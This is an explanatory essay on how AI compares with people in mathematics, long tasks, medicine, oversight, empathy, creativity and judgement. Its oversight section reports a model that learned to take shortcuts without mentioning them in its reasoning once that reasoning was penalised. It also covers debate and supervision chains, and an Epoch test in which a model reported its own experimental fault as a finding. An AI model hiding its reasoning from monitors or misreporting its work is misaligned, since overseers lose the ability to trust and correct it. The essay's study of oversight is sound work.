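Alpöge's account of the work recalls freestyle chess. In the announcement that thezvi reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he had steered his work with Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. A specialist still contributed to the most famous result of the year, while most of October's solutions needed nobody except the person who typed the prompt. People also contributed to those solutions through earlier research. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

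Mathematicians have more reason than Go players to be troubled by losing to AI. Go professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, djbinder points out, but once someone has proved a theorem it stays proved. In an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, discussed in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, about 70% had become more doubtful about their future in the field since mid-July, while only 9% saw it as brighter. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said that on two occasions an OpenAI model solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found it "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

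In mathematics, people do disagree about the goal of the contest. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks and might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues also signed. AI is far ahead at establishing which statements are true, but a proof of 17 million lines is only a first step if the goal is for people to understand why they are true.

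### How long a task AI can finish

METR has tried to put work of very different kinds on one scale by using human time. Its staff ask skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. With t as the human time and h and β as numbers fitted for each model, the curve can be written:

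chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR calls h the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

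Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. If β is 1, which is close to what METR found for the leading model of March 2025, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 7 hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic and its human testers too few and unrepresentative. He draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differed from real work: a computer could score every task, none involved dealing with other agents, and few penalised mistakes. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that needed judgement.

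OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's definition, that puts the horizon at around two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human times and METR tested different models on different work. But a shorter horizon is what one would expect when tasks are less clearly defined. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy investor and author Ramez Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

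Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a reason for the gap. The measures on which progress has sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers millions of times. Automatic checking also makes an activity a good contest, so contests probably overstate how far AI has come in everything else. Other work isn't necessarily safe, though, because OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which means their success rate on messy work had doubled in seven months.

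## Experiments on people working with AI and checking it

Most people who encounter AI at work use it rather than compete with it. Someone who can't match a machine may still be worth paying if the two do better together than the machine does alone, as people and chess engines did for some years after Deep Blue's victory. Employers may also need people to supervise AI, because a machine that is nearly always right still makes mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on both roles, and the results are worse for the human partner than supporters of teamwork had hoped.

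### Human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguished two ways a team can succeed. Human augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone. Human-AI synergy means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. A company would look at augmentation when deciding whether to buy AI for its staff, and at synergy when deciding whether to keep the staff.

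From 5,126 papers they kept the 74 that reported how well the people, the AI and the team each performed. These papers described 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and supplied 370 comparisons. To combine measures as different as accuracy and writing quality, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread of scores. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

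g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of scores

Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so an average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Teams did worse than the stronger partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss is small, but on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger partner. This comparison slightly disadvantages teams, because the stronger partner was picked after the scores were known, so its score partly reflects luck. A real organisation also may not know in advance which partner is stronger.

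Results also varied with who was better at the task and with the kind of task. When people alone did better than the AI alone, teams beat the people by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Compared with the better of the two working alone, teams did worse by 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people doing creative work can give the AI the routine parts and keep the parts that need insight. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

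Some researchers thought this picture was too gloomy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, reported that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed neither a gain nor a loss. A re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that most experiments gave participants few ways to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teams given this feedback seemed to do somewhat better, perhaps because people need it to learn when to trust the AI.

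The loss persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the explanation for creation tasks, but experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

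Peer review takes time, so most of the AI systems in those 420 papers were probably weaker than the ones people use now. Newer systems are unlikely to strengthen the case for teams, because teams in the 2024 analysis gained when people were the stronger partner, and that will happen less often as AI improves.

Neither synergy figure covers work that one of the partners can't do alone, because the comparison needs a separate score for each. For example, a doctor who can feel a patient's abdomen and an AI that has learned from most of the medical literature may together manage a case that the AI could not handle by itself. A study of that case would have no score for the AI alone, so it could not be evidence for or against synergy.

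### Trials in medicine

Medicine has some of the best evidence on people working with AI, because hospitals can randomly assign patients or doctors to work with or without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the trials and found clear benefits in spotting things in images. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most low-scoring ones then went to a single radiologist. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while reading work fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more tumours. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives.

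Software that highlights suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy has also helped doctors. In a trial with 685 patients, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

AI has helped doctors less when they have to work out what is wrong from a patient's whole story. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them using GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly, though they treated that comparison as exploratory. The physicians may have gained so little because they had little practice in questioning a language model, a possibility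 that led other researchers to run the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*.

GPT-4 was more useful in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care. It raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case. The benefit may also depend on how much the doctor already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

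Microsoft reported a much wider gap between doctors and AI in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its test imitates the way doctors collect evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must ask a "gatekeeper" model for every further detail. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of physicians who question each other's diagnoses and choose the tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it solved 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36.1%. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

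Specialists or hospital teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, but Microsoft tested neither, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The exchanges took place in writing, and the gatekeeper could invent a plausible answer when a patient's file held none, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. No patient received treatment, so we can't tell from the scores whether anyone would have recovered sooner. The study also compared the system with doctors working alone, so it didn't test how well a doctor would do with the system's help. Specialists might have closed much of the gap on the journal cases. They would probably have made less difference on the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points, because generalists see such patients every day.

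Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and some evidence from real consultations already exists. The Jerusalem Post's *AI may be better than physicians at making clinical decision* described 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles, where an AI system made recommendations before each video call. Four experienced physicians later rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67%. The researchers did not record whether the treating physicians had read the AI's advice, so it is unclear whether they rejected good advice or never saw it.

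### Knowing when to overrule the machine

A person who checks a machine's answers helps only by changing the wrong ones, and has to do so without changing too many of the right ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a person looks at every answer and may replace it:

1. Among the 10 wrong answers, the person notices 5 and corrects them, which adds 5 correct answers.
2. Among the 90 right answers, the person wrongly doubts 9 and replaces them with mistakes, which removes 9.
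3. The team ends up with 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 correct answers, 4 fewer than the AI alone.

This person has decent judgement, overruling half of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones. They still do harm because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so they spoil more answers than they fix.

If p is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the person spoils, then:

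team accuracy = p − p × s + (1 − p) × c

The person improves on the AI only if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold rises steeply as the AI gets better:

| AI's accuracy alone | How many times likelier the person must be to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments in which the same researchers used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was 73% accurate. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes that the AI made in every 100 photographs. People who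 know a subject well also tend to know when a suggestion about it is wrong.

A person whose checking makes the results worse overall can improve them by reviewing only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Suppose the AI in the worked example flags 20 answers as doubtful, of which 12 are right and 8 are wrong, and the same person reviews only those. They correct half of the 8 and wrongly change a tenth of the 12, which adds 4 correct answers and removes about 1. The team ends up with about 93 correct answers, compared with 86 when the person reviews everything. The Los Angeles clinic's system similarly gave no advice in about 20% of cases, when it was too uncertain. In the 2024 analysis, showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference, perhaps because they could still overrule it when it was confident and right. Dividing cases this way works only if the AI's uncertainty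 is a good guide to its mistakes, and it leaves the person with less to do each time the AI improves.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

In the same example, a person who accepted every answer would score 90, which is better than 86. Deferring to a good machine is often sensible, but a supervisor who always defers catches none of its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

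Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified most images when the suggestion was wrong.

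*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level people reached without AI. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check for themselves, which may make a superintelligence especially hard to supervise. Having the AI explain its answers doesn't reliably solve this, since explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both findings make sense if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI, because that raises their scores as long as the AI is usually right.

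Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to supervise it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, although every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right for one before-and-after comparison.

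Go professionals have improved since superhuman programs appeared, so using AI doesn't always erode skill. They study with the program and then play their games without it, which keeps them in practice. The doctors, by contrast, had AI help during the procedure itself.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary running. They also watch badly, because even a motivated person can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Bainbridge noted that the first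 supervisors of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

Her remedy was to train operators, and she concluded that those running the most reliable systems might need the most training because they get the least practice. Airlines follow this advice by making pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. But rehearsal is expensive and works only for failures that somebody has anticipated.

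### Supervising a stronger system

Bainbridge's operators could once have run the plant themselves, but people supervising a superintelligence would be checking work they could never have done. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight and study it by having weaker judges, people or less capable models, supervise stronger systems.

In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't find the answer alone. Its supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge understands little of the subject. In experiments, judges who read a debate have usually chosen the right answer more often than judges who heard from a single AI that might have been arguing for the wrong one. Debate has helped most when the debaters could see a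 document hidden from the judge, because each could quote it against the other. It has helped less, and less consistently, when the judge had all the facts but couldn't follow the reasoning, a position supervisors of a superintelligence would often be in.

Other experiments have varied the gap in ability by pairing weaker supervisors with stronger systems in games and simulated tasks. Supervisors succeed less often as the gap widens, and how quickly their success falls depends on the task. One possible response is a chain, in which people supervise a slightly stronger AI, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Small gaps make each link more reliable, but the chain fails if any link fails. If each of five links worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 59% of the time. Most of this research uses weak models in place of people, so it is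 better evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap widens than of how well human supervisors would do.

Supervisors have also relied on reading a model's reasoning, the notes it writes in ordinary language before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like better behaviour, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training had taught the model to write less about its shortcuts, not necessarily to take fewer of them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves some of the evidence, but even at the original 11.2%, a supervisor who trusted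 the notes would miss about one shortcut in nine.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Programmers already face this problem in practice. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. But an engineer who needed 10 minutes to read a day's code in 2024 would now need more than seven and a half hours. Reviewers can't realistically read every line carefully, so they have to concentrate on the riskiest changes and trust automated tests or other AI systems for much of the rest.

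Academic computer science has a similar difficulty. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore limited authors to five submissions, made the submissions public with the authors' names attached, and required a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The video makes it harder to submit a paper that no author understands and spares reviewers from having to discover this themselves, but it can't establish that a theorem is true.

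Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a general theory of this shortage. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and trustworthy checking becomes the scarce input. Companies have an incentive to release unchecked work because they keep the profits while other people bear some of the risk. The economists call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it fails to do what people wanted.

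They also restate Bainbridge's point about the next generation in economic terms. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work stops producing the experts it will need to check the AI's work. Senior staff meanwhile turn their knowledge into training data for AI. If the theory is right, people will be paid to verify AI's work for some time, but fewer will be qualified to do it.

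The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that human time will continue to limit checking. Checking is often much easier than doing, and new tools can make it easier still.

### Checking without matching the machine

AI can do some of the checking. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the studies for their 2026 analysis, then had a model from a different company recheck a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions based on the full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The researchers also checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves. They warned that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

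A second checker helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 1%, but if they have the same blind spots, they still miss 10%. Catalini and colleagues argue that such shared blind spots are why using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Replacing one AI with a person doesn't fully solve the problem, because people and AI often rely on the same literature and assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. AI checking is most convincing when the checker produces something a person can confirm quickly, such as the exact input that makes a program crash.

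Formal proof, like the kind Lean checks, goes further because no one has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A person still has to check the formal statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. The method also works for software when someone can specify exactly what a program should do. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in the right order. Nobody can write such a specification for a fair divorce settlement or a good school, so formal proof cannot check much of the most important work.

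Sampling takes less work and can be used on almost anything, but it is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 documents and a supervisor reads a random 200 of them. If 1,000 documents contain mistakes, the supervisor should see about 20 of them and get a good estimate of the error rate. If only 10 documents contain a disastrous mistake, the supervisor has about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Sampling is therefore much better suited to a business that can tolerate a few bad documents than to a nuclear plant.

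A supervisor can also have the authority to stop a system without matching its skill. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tried this with AMIE, a chatbot that questioned patients before their appointments, as TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reported in October 2026. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, a doctor watched every conversation live and could interrupt if the patient was at risk, was very distressed or asked to stop. A supervisor can recognise those signs without being better at diagnosis than AMIE. None of the 98 conversations in the analysis needed stopping, although the supervisors noted one invented fact and stepped in to clarify clinical points in five. But assigning a doctor to each conversation saves no labour, and a doctor watching twenty at once would face Bainbridge's problem of staying alert while almost nothing happens.

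People often have this kind of authority over others who know more than they do. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive whose job they couldn't do, and a patient can refuse surgery. This partly answers Harari's remark that chickens do not control humans, since control can rest on legal and practical power as well as intelligence. This answer applies only to AI systems that cannot evade a stop order, and whether people will keep that power is partly a political question.

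The authority to stop a system is also of little use if nobody can do the work afterwards. A clinic can switch off a faulty program the same day if its doctors can still find adenomas unaided. Otherwise, it may have to keep using the program or cancel appointments. Staying in control may therefore require paying some people to keep practising work that machines do better, which conflicts with the advice to stop competing with machines.

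## Tests of empathy, creativity and judgement

People who accept that machines calculate better usually name other abilities they expect to keep. Vallor (2024), a University of Edinburgh philosopher who objects to calling fast problem-solvers "superhuman", named empathy, moral intelligence and conscious self-reflection in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. *What's left for humans?*, an essay on the advantages AI has over people, adds the arts and human presence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI lags on open-ended tasks, where no one can check success automatically. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed to perception and movement.

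People who call empathy, creativity or judgement distinctively human may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

| Ability | People do it better | It matters to others that a person does it | Only people have the experience behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | People write more comforting replies | Comfort is worth more when a person offers it | Only people feel for someone in distress |
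| Creativity | People have more original ideas | Audiences care who made the work | Only people have something to express |
| Moral judgement | People give wiser advice | People want an adviser who can be held responsible | Only people feel guilt |
| Open-ended judgement | People choose better what is worth doing | Clients want someone to answer for the choice | Only people care how it turns out |
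| Physical skill | People are more dexterous | Patients want a human touch | Only people feel what they touch |

Researchers can test whether people do something better by hiding who produced each piece of work and asking judges to score it. They can test whether a human source matters by putting different labels on the same work, or by letting people choose whom they deal with. No accepted test can settle whether only people have the underlying experience. Every method scores what a system produces, and a model trained on many human descriptions of grief could write movingly about grief whether or not it felt any. Vallor calls AI tools "dark inside". She may well be right, but she relies on argument rather than measurement. Her claim is also compatible with the forecast of superintelligence, which is about the work a system can do and leaves open what, if anything, it feels.

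### Empathy

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) reviewed 15 studies in which judges compared chatbots' written replies to patients with those of health professionals. In 13 of them, the judges rated the chatbot as more empathetic. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, so a typical chatbot reply scored higher than about 81% of the professionals' replies. Some of the gap may reflect time rather than ability, because the professionals were often answering briefly between other duties, while chatbots write at length without getting tired.

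*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared replies from an AI with replies from people. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and even when participants knew which replies came from the AI. However, they were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and the person in trouble may want something different.

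Researchers have therefore also asked the recipients. In one experiment from the same paper, people felt more heard after an AI's reply than after a person's, but they also felt more heard when they believed a person had replied. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people who knew the true source felt about equally heard by either.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) measured the label's effect in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, but recipients who were told that a person had written them found them more empathetic and supportive. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that, in similar research, people found a "human" reply less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited it.

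So the comfort came partly from believing that someone had cared, although in these studies no one had. This supports the claim that a human source matters to people, but it also means a company could provide the same comfort by lying about who wrote the messages. The studies didn't test whether the AI felt anything, since the words were identical under both labels.

People also act on this preference. In *People choose to receive human empathy*, participants who could pick the source tended to pick a person, even though they rated the AI's empathy more highly. Earlier experiments had mostly assigned people to one or the other, so they could not show that many would not have chosen the AI. Outside the laboratory, the choice is often between an AI now and a person days later, and a preference for people protects human counsellors less when there are too few of them.

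Nearly all of this evidence concerns short written messages, the medium that suits a language model best. It doesn't cover a friend noticing that something is wrong before being told, or bringing dinner. One study of a 25-minute conversation found that people benefited emotionally from talking about their feelings whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine. Part of the benefit seems to come from putting a problem into words, which requires little from the listener.

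### Creativity

Psychologists usually measure creativity by testing divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. A program measures the distance between two words by how differently people use them in a large body of text, then scores the first seven valid words:

score = 100 × average distance across all 21 pairs

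*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several language models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for words as different in meaning as possible. "Cat" and "parliament", for example, are further apart than "cat" and "dog". GPT-4, the best model, scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin.

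The result is easy to overinterpret, in favour of either models or people. A program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would score very well, so a high score is a sign of creativity only in minds that find it hard to escape their own associations. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the top tenth of 100,000 people against a model's typical answer. Models would look better too if one wrote 100,000 lists and someone kept the best tenth. But picking the best lists takes judgement, and models are weaker at that.

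Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study. The proofs AI produced in 2026 are stronger evidence of originality than any list of nouns, because a proof that eluded specialists for decades must contain some step they missed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the writer Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers. In one attempt, it made a short film with a twist ending, which he judged to be on the level of a human expert making a film with code alone. This is one enthusiast's opinion of one film, but anyone who claims that the best people are still more creative than AI now has to specify the field.

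A less obvious weakness of AI is that it can make people's writing more alike when many of them use it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories by writers who could see five AI ideas as 8.1% more novel and 9% more useful than those written without help, and weaker writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, but the AI-assisted stories resembled each other more.

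*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) found that people using ChatGPT came up with less varied product ideas. When participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people working without ChatGPT were all distinct.

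Variety matters because a brainstorm is usually only as useful as its best idea. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 independent ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If 100 people using the same model come up with only 6 distinct ideas, the best will be about 1.3 standard deviations above the model's average. The model's ideas would then have to be about 1.2 standard deviations better than people's, on average, for the best ideas from each group to be equally good.

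A person who is less creative than the model can still improve a group's results by thinking of something the model wouldn't. But developers could reduce that contribution by training models to vary their answers more, and users can already get some variety by asking for it.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* that people valued the same pictures less when they were labelled as made by AI. Market data can better show how much extra people pay for human work.

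### Moral advice

Researchers have no answer key for moral problems, so they have mostly asked people which advice they think is better. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), 900 Americans rated advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and from OpenAI's GPT-4o on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, Appiah's column in The New York Times. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

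In an earlier experiment, Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to compare pairs of moral explanations, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue. After learning that one explanation in each pair came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance would predict. The researchers suggested that participants may have recognized GPT-4's explanations because they were better.

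These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, which may differ from how good it was. Fluent, balanced prose impresses readers, but wise advice is sometimes unwelcome. Appiah is also a single expert, and he writes to interest newspaper readers as well as to help one correspondent. Still, the experiments show that most people can't rely on their own sense of quality to tell when a machine lacks the competence to advise on ethics.

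Consistency is a more objective test, since an adviser whose answer depends on how the question is worded is unreliable whatever the right answer is. Suppose one person asks whether to report a colleague's small fraud, and another in the same situation asks whether to keep quiet about it. An adviser who says "no" to both has told the first to stay silent and the second to speak up. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" in this way. The models also had a stronger preference for inaction over action than a representative sample of Americans. The researchers traced these habits partly to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so newer training could remove them or add others.

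People also trust moral advice less when they know it comes from a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports experiments in which about 2,600 participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones giving the same advice. One sensible reason is that a human adviser can be blamed, and may feel bad, if the advice does harm. Blind ratings leave this out because raters don't know who gave the advice. Even if an AI's advice were reliably better, whether anyone ought to defer to it would be a separate question.

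### Judgement in open-ended work

Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work to test whether they could take on a vague assignment and decide for themselves what would count as doing it well, which ratings of a single reply can't show. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had one attempt and no human help, but it was given its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Epoch scored the results against rubrics that listed the points an employee's work would have to satisfy.

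The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one mistake, in which Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A person might make the same error with the setting, but a good researcher who saw so many empty results would first suspect a fault in the experiment.

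*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a second round with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

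A score of 82% with no finished task sounds contradictory, but some arithmetic makes sense of it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the table shows why a model can improve for a long time while an employer notices little, and then become able to do whole tasks quite quickly. This has already happened with basic chart-making at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

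Epoch's staff wrote the standard, and some of it is house style that no outsider would know. A human recruit would also fall short in the first week, but would then improve with feedback, which the models never got. The test therefore slightly understates the models' talent, but it is a fair test of whether they can replace the staff, because the job includes learning from feedback.

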